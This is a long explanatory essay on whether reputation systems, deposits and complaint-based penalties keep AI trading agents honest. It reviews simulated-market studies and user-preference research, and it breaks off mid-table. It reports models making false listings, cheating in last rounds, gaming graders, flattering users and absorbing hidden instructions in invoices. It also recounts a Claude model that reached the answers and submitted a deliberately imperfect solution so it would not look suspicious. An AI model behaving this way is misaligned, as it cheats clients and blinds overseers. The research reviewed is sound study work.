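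Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, expect this gap to grow as agents work for longer with less supervision. They compare it to a legal system that could punish Wal-Mart for an employee's crime but could not punish the employee. The company can choose and supervise its staff more carefully, but it can't know everything they intend to do. An agent's operator may also be bankrupt, abroad or impossible to find.

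They conclude that the law needs ways to influence agents directly, whether or not the agents are conscious. A penalty could deter a capable agent if it made the agent's own goals harder to achieve, but it would have to reach a lasting entity with stable goals and something to lose. The algorithmic corporations mentioned earlier are meant to be such entities. Their AI managers would need the corporation's money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they would have a reason to avoid fines.

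Hadfield and Koh also consider giving agents assets that a court could seize. But this works only if the agents have long-term goals that require the assets. A fine next month would not deter an agent whose only goal is to finish today's batch. Arbel and colleagues discuss the objection that AI systems that own property could gradually take power away from people. For now it is simpler to require a stake from the operator, who already cares about money and can choose safer models, limit what Abacus may pay out and watch for unusual transfers.

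### When the end is in sight

A reputation gives an operator no reason to be honest on his last job. If Abacus's operator plans to retire in June, he can collect fees until his final week and then take the $1,000. If clients know the date, they will avoid that week, which makes the previous week the last one, and the same reasoning then applies to that week. The rise in complaints just before eBay sellers left may partly reflect this problem. Friedman and Resnick avoid the problem by assuming that players never know when they will leave.

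Being able to sell a name could give an operator who plans to retire a reason to protect its record. Friedman and Resnick cite work by Tadelis in which a seller keeps his record clean to the end because he can privately sell his name when he leaves. Sales of ERC-8004 names, however, are public. If clients discount a record after every sale, the retiring operator has less reason to protect it. If they don't, he keeps that reason, but a careless operator can buy his record, which makes records a worse guide to which agents are reliable.

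An operator who replaces a model keeps the name and its future income, so the replacement does not create a last job for the operator. It might create one for the model, if the model cares about its own future and knows it is about to be replaced. It is unclear whether models reason this way. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in several games, including a version of the cooperate-or-cheat game that was announced in advance to last ten rounds.

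Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, the last. A partner who had watched it for nine rounds would have had no warning of this change. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, when people typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in any round. The models played for points, and Affonso notes that Claude may simply not have reasoned backwards from the end.

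Other experiments also found large differences between models. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), older Gemini models cheated more as the chance of another round fell, while OpenAI's became more forgiving when the chance of the game ending rose from 10% to 25%. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that smaller models cooperated no less in the last round. Newer versions can also behave differently from older ones. Affonso found that overall cooperation fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8% to 57% between versions of Google's Flash models. An operator who changes models may therefore unknowingly change how his agent behaves on a last job.

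### Mistakes are not betrayals

All these calculations are about deliberate cheating, so they don't cover what to do when Abacus misreads a scanned table. In the model in *Tempting the Agent*, effort always produces the expected feedback, so honest agents never fail through bad luck.

Real operators sometimes fail by accident, and clients may not be able to tell an accident from a theft. Suppose Abacus's operator is honest, but in one week out of 200 a software fault sends the clients' money to the wrong account. If the marketplace treats this as theft, he loses his $200 stake and 23 weeks of income, together worth about $1,230. This risk costs him an average of about $6 a week, or an eighth of his profit. That gives him a reason to fix the fault if he can, but it also makes honest work less attractive.

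Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that breaks a contract by accident should stay on a blacklist forever. They note that erasing old records can sometimes improve a market, for instance by keeping clients from crowding around a few agents with long histories. But forgiveness also helps people who cheat, because they can claim they made a mistake. Friedman and Resnick therefore accept that players must suffer for honest errors. If a directory forgives every operator's first "software fault", Cobalt's operator can steal from his clients once and keep his name.

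## What happened when AI agents traded under reputation systems?

The calculations in the previous section assume that a seller weighs future income against a quick gain, which an AI model may not do. Several research teams have had models act as sellers in simulated markets where cheating is profitable, and recorded how the models responded to ratings, penalties and deposits.

### Ratings with and without a deposit

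Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, set up a market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all GPT-4o agents. Each run lasted ten rounds. Each round, every seller chose whether to make good or poor items and how to describe them. Buyers saw the description, the price and the seller's good and bad ratings, but learned the true quality only after paying. The platform fixed the prices, so the way to cheat was to sell a poor item as a good one.

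In a second version of the market, sellers could also attach a "truth warrant" to an item. This is an $8 deposit from the seller that goes to the buyer if the buyer shows that the description was false. Each challenge costs the buyer $1.

A good item costs $4 to make and is worth $12 to the buyer. A poor one costs $2 to make and is worth $4. Anything described as good sells for $8.

| One sale at $8 | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
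|---|---|---|
| Good item, described honestly | $4 | $4 |
| Poor item described as good, no warrant | $6 | −$4 |
| Poor item described as good, warrant challenged | −$2 | $3 |

A false warrant earns less than honest work as soon as buyers challenge more than a quarter of the false ones. Lei and colleagues ran each version of the market five times, with these average results per run:

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
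|---|---|---|
| Items sold | 357 | 462 |
| Poor items sold as good | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Dishonest sales fell by more than two thirds, and both sides earned more because sellers made many more good items. But this wasn't a fair test of the ratings, because buyers had enough money to buy everything on sale, so no seller lost a customer over a bad rating. Sellers would have earned the most by lying about every item. With the $18 it could spend each round, a seller could earn $54 by making nine poor items and passing them off as good, or $16 by making four good ones. Only about 13% of sales were dishonest, so the GPT-4o sellers were much more honest than they had a financial reason to be.

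Money does not easily explain the effect of the warrants either. Warrants were optional, so a seller could still lie without one and keep the $6. The 14 dishonest sales per run brought in $84, exactly $6 each, so no seller lost a deposit unless the profit figures leave out lost deposits. The sellers' instructions in this version described the penalty for misleading claims, and reading about it may have been enough to make GPT-4o more careful.

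The results also changed a lot with the details of the simulation. In further runs, the researchers let sellers message one another and started the conversation with bad news about platform fees, a price war or a loan repayment. They expected this pressure to encourage fraud, but with ratings alone, sellers made only 7 to 10 dishonest sales per run, fewer than with warrants in the main experiment. Adding warrants cut this to none with the platform fees and one with the loan repayment, but made little difference in the price war (8.0 against 9.8). Because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and each condition had only five runs, the direction of the main result is more reliable than its size.

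Sellers could also wipe out their ratings and start again, which they did about 11 times per run in ratings-only runs. When the researchers asked each seller to imagine that the current round was the last, every one chose to sell poor goods. The researchers offered only two answers and mentioned that the market would delete the seller's reputation, so the question may have prompted that choice. But sellers also wrote more about deception in their reasoning about false listings during the last three rounds.

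For an earlier experiment with human buyers, reported in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025) recruited 250 people for about 5,000 rounds of sales. According to Lei and colleagues, who borrowed their warrant design, the AI sellers advertised falsely when ratings were the only check on them, and warrants reduced the deception. A working paper from the same project, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), estimates that warrants raised sales nearly twice as much as reputation did and shortened the wait for a product's first sale by nearly half the length of the experiment. Warrants could therefore help new operators, who have no record but can put up a deposit on the first day.

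A warrant works only for claims that somebody can check. In the simulation, a challenge cost $1 and always produced the right verdict. Abacus's operator could similarly warrant that the agent will find at least nine of any ten errors the invoice firm plants. He could not usefully warrant "careful checking", because the firm couldn't prove him wrong.

### A penalty that forgives ordinary complaints

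In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty for marketplaces that can't check claims but may receive complaints, some of which satisfied customers make by mistake. They built simulated markets from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands and had AI sellers write the product listings. The sellers ran on four older models: Gemma 3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

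First they tested whether asking for honesty was enough. They told each seller to list a feature only if the product had it, and then added pressure to compete. Between 63 and 80% of the features sellers added were false. Some of this may have come from conflicting instructions. In one version of the pressure, they told sellers that beating competitors was their "ONLY objective", and the other version ended with "Ignore generic disclaimers." A model could reasonably take either as overriding the request for honesty.

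Rewording the request did not solve the problem. The researchers tried six versions, including a polite one, a strict one and a checklist. The most effective was a warning that false claims would lead to complaints, a worse reputation and a penalty. Under one kind of pressure, this warning reduced false features to 43% for Gemini and 48% for GPT-4.1 mini, but the figures were still 72% for Llama and 81% for Gemma.

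Their penalty rule, CARP, uses only complaints and the seller's current reputation, which runs from 0 to 1. With the settings they derived for their simulation, the reputation a seller loses in a round is

penalty = *c* × (1 + 3.6 × reputation) × (complaint rate − 7.5%),

or zero if the complaint rate is below 7.5%. The marketplace chooses *c* to set the overall strength of the penalty. A seller also regains a little reputation each round.

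About 5% of satisfied buyers in the simulation complain by mistake, so an honest seller normally stays below the limit and loses nothing. Suppose *c* is 1 and a dishonest seller has a complaint rate of 17.5%, ten percentage points above the limit. The seller loses 0.28 if its reputation is 0.5 and 0.46 if its reputation is perfect.

The rule is stricter with well-regarded sellers because buyers examine their claims less closely, so each lie produces fewer complaints. A penalty that ignored reputation would therefore be most lenient with the sellers buyers trust most. Yang and colleagues assumed rather than measured how quickly scrutiny falls as reputation rises, so another market might need a figure quite different from 3.6.

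Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP because it forgives the usual level of complaints, compared with 96% under a penalty based on the Beta formula and 91% under a strong flat penalty. But the marketplace has to know the usual level. Yang and colleagues suggest estimating it from the sellers with the fewest complaints, which works as long as nearly honest sellers are the largest group.

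### Did the sellers learn from the penalty?

A penalty can protect buyers even if sellers keep lying, because a seller with a poor reputation gets fewer customers. The simulation's demand formula guaranteed this effect. It did not guarantee that the penalty would also deter sellers from lying, and Yang and colleagues added a reminder called SPARC to help with that.

The reminder appears only after a seller's reputation has fallen. It tells the seller that its reputation and sales have dropped because of a change it made to its last listing, and includes the instruction "Reverse that specific change this round." It does not mention honesty or identify the false claim. The reminder stays for the rest of the run in one version, but in the other it disappears once the seller's reputation recovers, and sellers then tended to start lying again.

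To find out why sellers changed, the researchers compared them with sellers who could lie without penalty. A seller following an order to be honest should be honest in both situations, while a self-interested one should lie only when lying doesn't reduce its sales. Sellers who could lie without penalty never lost reputation, so they never saw the reminder, and its wording could not have influenced them.

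Some sellers instead received a neutral note of about the same length, asking them to review how they organised their listings. It appeared in the same rounds as the reminder would have, to check whether any interruption made sellers more careful. Each of the 30 markets had 30 sellers and ran for six rounds. The table gives the results for the permanent reminder.

| What the seller saw | Lying was free | Lying cost reputation |
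|---|---|---|
| No note | Many false features | Not in the comparison |
| Neutral note | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| Reminder | Not in the comparison | 17 to 62 percentage points fewer |

Nearly all of the improvement therefore came with the reminder. The penalty alone hardly affected what sellers wrote, even though they lost customers because of it. With the reminder, the two models that lied most cut their false features by 57 and 62 points, and the other two by 17 and 34.

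Yang and colleagues conclude that the sellers became honest out of self-interest. But the reminder contains an order, and a seller that merely obeyed it would also have removed the false claim. The empty cell in the bottom row of the table leaves this possibility open. Giving the same reminder to sellers that lose nothing by lying would help distinguish the two explanations.

Some evidence supports the researchers' view. In every round, they told another group of sellers that false claims lead to complaints and lost sales. These sellers often mentioned the connection in their reasoning, but about half of the features they added were still false, compared with 6 to 31% for sellers who received the reminder. So knowing the rule was not enough. But this group was not told to reverse anything, so the comparison doesn't prove the researchers' view.

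The reminder would also be hard to impose on an unwilling operator, because the operator decides what his agent reads. If a marketplace sent such notices, an operator who profits from false claims could filter them out, while an honest one who saw his sales falling could rewrite his agent's instructions.

Because CARP forgives some complaints, a seller that calculated perfectly could get away with a little deception. But when the researchers told sellers about the limit and asked them to stay just below it, the models misjudged it badly. Between 47 and 77% of the features they added were false, and their reputations collapsed. The rule stops working when misled buyers complain hardly more often than satisfied ones, which is likely for many credence goods.

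### Services that buyers cannot judge

Erlei and Meub's experiment, mentioned in the first section, used the newer GPT-5.1 in a market for expert services. Four sellers competed for four buyers over 16 rounds. Each buyer had either a serious problem or a minor one and didn't know which. An expensive treatment fixed both, but a cheap one fixed only the minor one. The seller knew what the buyer needed and chose the treatment, then which price to charge.

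In half of the markets, buyers could recognise a seller they had used before, but they still had no public record of sellers. In the other half, the researchers reshuffled the sellers' labels every round. They ran 15 markets for each combination of conditions and compared the results with those of human players in the 2011 experiment by Dulleck and colleagues. The table shows how often buyers with a serious problem got the cheap treatment.

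| Sellers | Buyers could not recognise sellers | Buyers could recognise sellers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1 with no stated goal | 99.8% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1 told to maximise its own payoff | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to care only about fairness | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1 told to maximise the joint payoff | 6% | 3% |

Reputation made GPT-5.1 slightly more honest when it had no stated goal, but had no effect when the model was told to be selfish. Its instructions mattered far more. Telling it to care about fairness or the joint payoff almost eliminated this kind of fraud, with or without reputation. But sellers that maximised the joint payoff charged so little that they lost money, which no real operator could sustain for long.

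Letting buyers recognise sellers raised the whole group's income from about $15 to $20 a round, out of a possible $24, when sellers had no stated goal, but reduced it from about $15 to $10 when sellers were selfish. Erlei and Meub found that buyers focused mainly on price and kept going back to sellers who had lost them money. Selfish sellers therefore had little reason to change.

### Gossip and cooperation

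RepuNet, the rating and gossip system from the first section, is the clearest success for reputation. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested it with 20 GPT-4o mini agents. They told some agents to care about the group and others to look after themselves. The agents played three games: one in which two players can each cooperate or cheat, one about joining an energy-saving scheme, and one in which an investor trusts a partner to share the profits.

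After each encounter, an agent assessed its own standing and its partner's. Ren and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which mattered. The table shows the share of agents cooperating at the end, averaged over five runs.

| | Cooperate or cheat | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
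| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

These effects are very large. Gossip added little, perhaps because about 90% of what agents passed on in the energy-saving game was positive. A warning that Cobalt misses duplicates is more useful to the invoice firm than a compliment about Birch, so agents that mostly pass on praise would be a poor source of references.

Besides storing information, the full system repeatedly asked agents to reflect on how others saw them. This alone may have encouraged cooperation, much as the reminder did for Yang's sellers. Agents could also see whether a partner had cooperated, and they didn't have to judge the quality of a service. No outsiders joined to praise friends or slander competitors.

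### A market with newer models

The most recent study, *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to an ordinary online marketplace. In it, 100 agents bought and sold second-hand goods, using items and prices from a public eBay sample. The agents wrote listings, bargained, arranged deliveries and could rate one another. The researchers ran three such markets for 30 simulated days each, one with GPT-5.5, one with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and one with GPT-5.4 mini.

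They then copied each market and used one of five models, four of them released in 2026, to control 20 of the agents. These 20 agents received ordinary instructions, tight sales targets or orders to exploit other traders. Covering every combination took 45 more runs of seven days each.

All five models sometimes promised the same item to several buyers, even under ordinary instructions to describe items truthfully and list only what they owned. Sales targets and deadlines raised the number of such attempts from 71 to 107. The next table shows the share of agreed sales that both sides confirmed as complete even though the seller had overstated the item's condition or did not have the item.

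| Model running the seller | Ordinary instructions | Told to exploit others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |
| All five | 15.4% | 33.4% |

The platform's own records showed almost none of this. It counted 86% of deals as complete under ordinary instructions and 83% when agents were told to exploit others, although the bad deals had more than doubled. A directory that ranked agents by completed deals would therefore have shown little difference. The exploitative agents also earned an average of $33 a week instead of $20.

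A client worried about a dishonest operator would have learned more from knowing which model the agent used. When told to cheat, GPT-5.5 did so only slightly more often than under ordinary instructions, while GPT-5.4 did so four times as often. GPT-5.4 mini's cheating rate also barely changed, but it already tried to list items it didn't own under ordinary instructions.

Some agents also made up claims about reputations, for example by citing reviews that did not exist. In the DeepSeek market, 259 of these claims reached other agents, but the researchers found no case of an agent acting on one.

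The simulation may exaggerate how easily cheating succeeds. In 356 of the 370 bad deals by agents told to exploit others, the buyer inspected the item first and still confirmed the sale. At a real meeting, a buyer would notice if the seller had brought no phone. When Wang and colleagues assumed that buyers discovered the problem during inspection and walked away, cheating brought almost no extra profit. Agents told to exploit others earned an average of $18.18 a week, compared with $17.65 for agents given ordinary instructions.

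Ratings did not stop the cheating, and new bad outcomes kept appearing in the last ten days of all three 30-day markets. The ratings stayed on throughout, so the results don't show how much worse the market would have been without them.

### From the laboratory to an open market

Only the sellers in the GPT-4o market could change their names in these experiments. If other agents could, they could escape CARP more easily by replacing a name that had a bad reputation (whitewashing), a problem *Tempting the Agent* warns of for reputation penalties in general. Warrants are less vulnerable because the seller has already put up the money. They also work in a seller's last week, when it no longer has a reason to protect its reputation.

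None of the experiments let one person control many false buyers, and CARP could be especially vulnerable to them. Suppose Birch has a perfect reputation and makes 100 sales in a round, with five mistaken complaints. Cobalt's operator then makes 15 more purchases from Birch under false names and complains about all of them. Birch's complaint rate rises from 5% to about 17%, and with *c* set at 1 it loses nearly half its reputation in one round. Because the rule is strictest for sellers with the best reputations, an attacker would gain most by targeting the most reliable agent.

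The experiments were also short. Yang's sellers had six rounds to work out that false claims were driving customers away, and the longest market ran for 30 simulated days. With more time, an agent that keeps good notes might make the connection without a reminder. It might also discover better ways to cheat, as the GPT-4o sellers did when they reset their ratings.

None of the selling models in these markets had a real operator. An operator whose income fell could respond by switching to a more honest model, or by telling the current one to exploit its clients before they leave.

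## Do users choose the more reliable agents?

An operator whose agent makes mistakes or cheats loses income only if clients leave. Before the invoice firm switches agents, it has to see some evidence of how reliable Abacus, Birch and Cobalt are, judge that evidence correctly and decide that switching is worth the trouble.

### What the makers of agents publish

Even the best-known agents come with little public evidence about safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected what companies had published by the end of 2025 about 30 prominent agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. Only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself and not just its underlying model. The makers of 25 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and the researchers found no information about outside tests for 23.

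Companies with these gaps may still have tested their agents. HubSpot, for instance, had an outside company try to break into its agents but published neither the method nor the results. Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct its entry and received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

Companies publish more about compliance than about safety results. The researchers found at least one compliance standard, typically covering data security, for 25 of the 30 agents. Corporate customers often insist on such certificates before they buy, which probably explains the difference. In that case, companies might also provide safety results if enough customers refused to buy without them.

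The index covers only agents that attract a lot of public interest or come from large or important companies. The two people who run Abacus may well publish nothing except their promise of 99% accuracy.

### Tests by outsiders

Independent testers can supply some of the missing evidence. In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by exploiting a loophole to get a good score without doing the work. Across 25 scenarios, the rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. With differences that large, the invoice firm would learn a good deal about Abacus by finding out which model it runs on.

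Even the lowest rate matters in daily use. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* cites Gray Swan's point that agents get chances to cheat many times a day. An agent that cheats at 0.8% of such chances, independently each time, has a 55% probability of cheating at least once in 100 chances.

The best model also depends on the risk. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places in the cheating test, but two Google models were best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both tests matter to the invoice firm, since a dishonest supplier could hide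 an instruction in an invoice telling the agent to approve payment.

Measured cheating rates vary between tests. On CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had an 11% probability of cheating and Grok 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Gray Swan's figures were 4.1% for Opus 5.5 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Claude cheated far less than Grok in both tests, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact rates. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, said that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control the cheating. An operator's instructions can therefore make an agent better or worse than its model's score suggests.

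Testers also miss things. Britain's AI Security Institute used a model to search agents' reasoning and actions for cheating. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may have missed some cases. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get far less time to study new models before release.

It is too early to know whether customers move to the models with better records. Gray Swan's tracker is days old, and its effect will be hard to isolate. The models that cheat least are among the newest, so a company that switches to one may just want a more capable model. A useful study would compare spending on models of similar price and ability before and after a tester published their cheating rates.

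Operators may also read the tracker more often than their clients do. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, gave the example of a company that wants to host an open-weight model itself and needs to know how it behaves. If Abacus's operator used the tracker to choose a model, the invoice firm could benefit without seeing the tracker itself. But the operator would have to want a more honest model, and that may depend on whether clients reward operators for using one.

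### Do people prefer accurate answers?

A client without test results has to judge an agent by its answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. Yet in an international survey by Coelho and Hale, people who were asked what they wanted from AI mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite that survey and compare it with people's reactions to real conversations. They used four versions of GPT-5.4 mini: one told to put accuracy before agreement, one told to be mildly agreeable, one told to be strongly agreeable, and an ordinary version with no special instructions. All four scored 53 to 54% on a test of general knowledge. But when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7%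 for the strongly agreeable one.

The researchers then had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of the four versions. People rated the ordinary version higher than the accurate one, although it gave in to pressure more easily. On five-point scales, the ordinary version averaged 4.41 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust, compared with 3.76 and 3.73 for the accurate version.

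Users may not have been rewarding inaccuracy, though. The questions they discussed had no correct answers, and the accurate version may have seemed colder as well as less agreeable. Naveed and Fain could not separate the effect of coldness from the effect of disagreement. Users also rated a more flattering version no higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one already agreed with users' stated views about 72% of the time on one test.

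In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. The flattering AI was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected from random choice. The people who chose it often explained that it understood them best. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, so many of them may have chosen it because it was pleasant to talk to. People hiring an agent for a task such as checking invoices presumably have other priorities.

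But flattery can also affect how people judge the work itself. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated the quality of flattering answers 9% higher on average. Naveed and Fain also cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which agreeable help could keep novices from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task. In Naveed and Fain's own practical task, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the four versions, and the finished emails were about equally good across versions. The emails were short and fairly easy to write, so there may have been little for honest criticism to improve.

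### How approval can favour the wrong agent

A modest preference for agreeable agents can outweigh a large difference in reliability if clients miss most failures. Suppose a careful agent fails its client in 2% of months and a careless one in 10%. Clients leave when they notice a failure, but they notice only 30% of failures. The careful agent therefore loses 0.6% of its clients each month because of failures, and the careless one loses 3%.

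The careful agent also admits when it can't read a page, asks the client to check things and questions invoices from the client's favourite supplier. Suppose another 4% of clients leave each month because this annoys them, while the careless agent's cheerful reports drive away only 1%. In total, the careful agent then loses about 4.6% of its clients a month and the careless one 4%. If both attract new clients at the same rate, the careless agent gradually takes over the market while failing five times as often. The careful agent would keep more of its clients than the careless one only if clients noticed more than 37.5% of failures.

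If Abacus's operator tries two sets of instructions and keeps the one that brings more renewals, he may make the agent less reliable without intending to or knowing it.

OpenAI had a similar experience in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. The company explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which weakened the influence of other signals that had kept flattery in check. People who tried the update before its full release seemed to like it, but OpenAI withdrew it within days, partly because other users complained publicly.

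Training can cause a related problem before any client sees the agent. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do good work, or it may learn to figure out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards only good work, a model that learned the first behaves identically to one that learned the second.

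Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other on documents that reversed these preferences. Both copies were then given a coding task in which they had to choose between finishing the work and keeping an explicit promise. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

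| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader's supposed wishes much more closely, whatever they were. None of these versions had gone through safety training, so models on sale may behave better. The experiment also concerned graders used in training, so it does not show that agents try to please the customers who review them. But a model with this habit could also try to maximise the invoice firm's rating, and a convincing monthly report may be the easiest way to do that.

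Such a model might also recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". If the invoice firm plants ten errors, they should look like ordinary ones.

### Rankings by popular vote

A public ranking can pool judgements from many more people than any one agent's reviews can. Chatbot Arena, one of the most popular rankings of models, shows a user two answers to the same question without naming the models and asks which is more helpful. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how Chatbot Arena combines these votes into a score like a chess rating. On the usual chess scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

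This design avoids some faults of star ratings. Hidden names prevent voters from favouring a famous brand, and one model's gain is another's loss, so the scores can't inflate as stars do. But voters choose the answer they find more helpful and may not check whether it is true. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* also warns that developers can fit their models too closely to the kinds of question popular there.

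*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised Chatbot Arena for letting a small group of developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered several versions in the real ranking and found that a developer could gain an advantage even when the versions were identical.

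A developer can raise its published score by testing identical versions of a model and publishing only the best result, because every score contains some luck. If chance gives scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten identical versions will score about 15 points too high on average.

Chatbot Arena's operators rejected the charge of unfairness in 2025, replying that they invited all developers to submit more models for testing and that it made no sense to publish scores for models the public could not use. The first point is a fair answer if every developer had the same chance, but smaller ones may not be able to afford ten versions. New votes after a model's release should gradually correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that was high because the developer had picked the version voters liked best, since the score measures what voters like.

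### Why clients stay with a worse agent

Even if the invoice firm suspects that Birch is better than Abacus, it may have good reasons not to switch. Suppose four of its 400 monthly invoices contain a serious error, each missed error costs $150, and Abacus catches 80% of them while Birch catches 90%. Birch would then save the firm $60 a month, or $40 if it charges $20 a month more than Abacus. Connecting Birch to the firm's accounts and setting it up to follow the firm's rules might take staff time worth $400, so the switch would take ten months to pay for itself.

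The firm also has to find out that Birch is better. It would need to test each agent on about 200 planted errors, according to the earlier formula for comparing two agents. At ten a month, that would take about 20 months. A busy owner could reasonably keep Abacus, so its operator can let quality slip a little without losing him.

An agent's reliability depends partly on its model, which some users can't change. Staufer and colleagues found that nine of the 30 agents they examined explicitly let users choose between models from different providers. HubSpot's platform selects the model automatically and uses only OpenAI's. Switching to another agent may not change the model either, because almost all of the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

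Users also tend to choose from what they already know. Agents often connect to outside tools through MCP (the Model Context Protocol), and *From Language to Action* (2026) notes that people usually find these tools by manual search or prior knowledge. Well-known tools therefore get most of the attention, while suitable but obscure ones go unused. A careful new agent can be overlooked in the same way, even if its few clients are very satisfied.

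An assistant that helps users choose may serve interests other than theirs. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) asked people to choose an e-book using either an AI shopping assistant or an ordinary search page, with the sponsored books picked at random. According to a summary in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), the e-book study's two experiments had 2,012 participants, who chose sponsored books much more often when the assistant promoted them than when a search page displayed them prominently. When the researchers offered people $1 instead of the book, they found no clear sign that those who had talked to the assistant valued their books less. That may be because a mediocre e-book does little harm. Someone steered to a careless tax adviser could lose much more.

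At work, the person who uses an agent often didn't choose it. Thirteen of the agents in the index are platforms for businesses. A manager compares prices and certificates and signs the contract, but the clerk who discovers that the agent missed a duplicate usually can't cancel the contract. Business buyers also have less public safety information. Staufer and colleagues found none for 66% of the safety questions they asked about business platforms, compared with 44% for chat agents. Large customers may receive test results privately, but that doesn't help small firms.

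### When an agent does the choosing

A buyer agent could remove several of these obstacles. It can read a thousand reviews, compare every price and complete the paperwork for a new supplier. Whether it picks the more reliable seller depends on which information it uses to choose.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to study this question. Buyer agents looked for restaurants or building contractors that met all of a customer's requirements at the lowest price, while other agents represented the businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

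As buyers, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers when the search gave them the three businesses that best matched the request. But when Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so it may do better with more reasoning. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

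The buyers also accepted the first offer far too readily. Depending on the model and the market, they took the first proposal they received 60 to 100% of the time and hardly ever took the third. In such a market, Abacus's operator would gain more by answering quickly than by checking invoices carefully, and a good record would not help Birch if its offer arrived a second late.

Bansal and colleagues then let some businesses lie in their descriptions, for example by claiming a place in the Michelin Guide or 50,000 satisfied customers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted these claims almost completely, but GPT-4o and two small open models sent more money to the businesses that lied. Hidden instructions worked even better against these three models and often won all of their payments. The market had no ratings, so the buyers could not check claims against past customers' experience.

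### How much is a rating worth to a buyer agent?

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested agents in an imitation online shop that did show ratings. In each trial, an agent chose one of eight products, and the researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. For a product with a 10% chance of being chosen, the table shows how one change would affect that chance.

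| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
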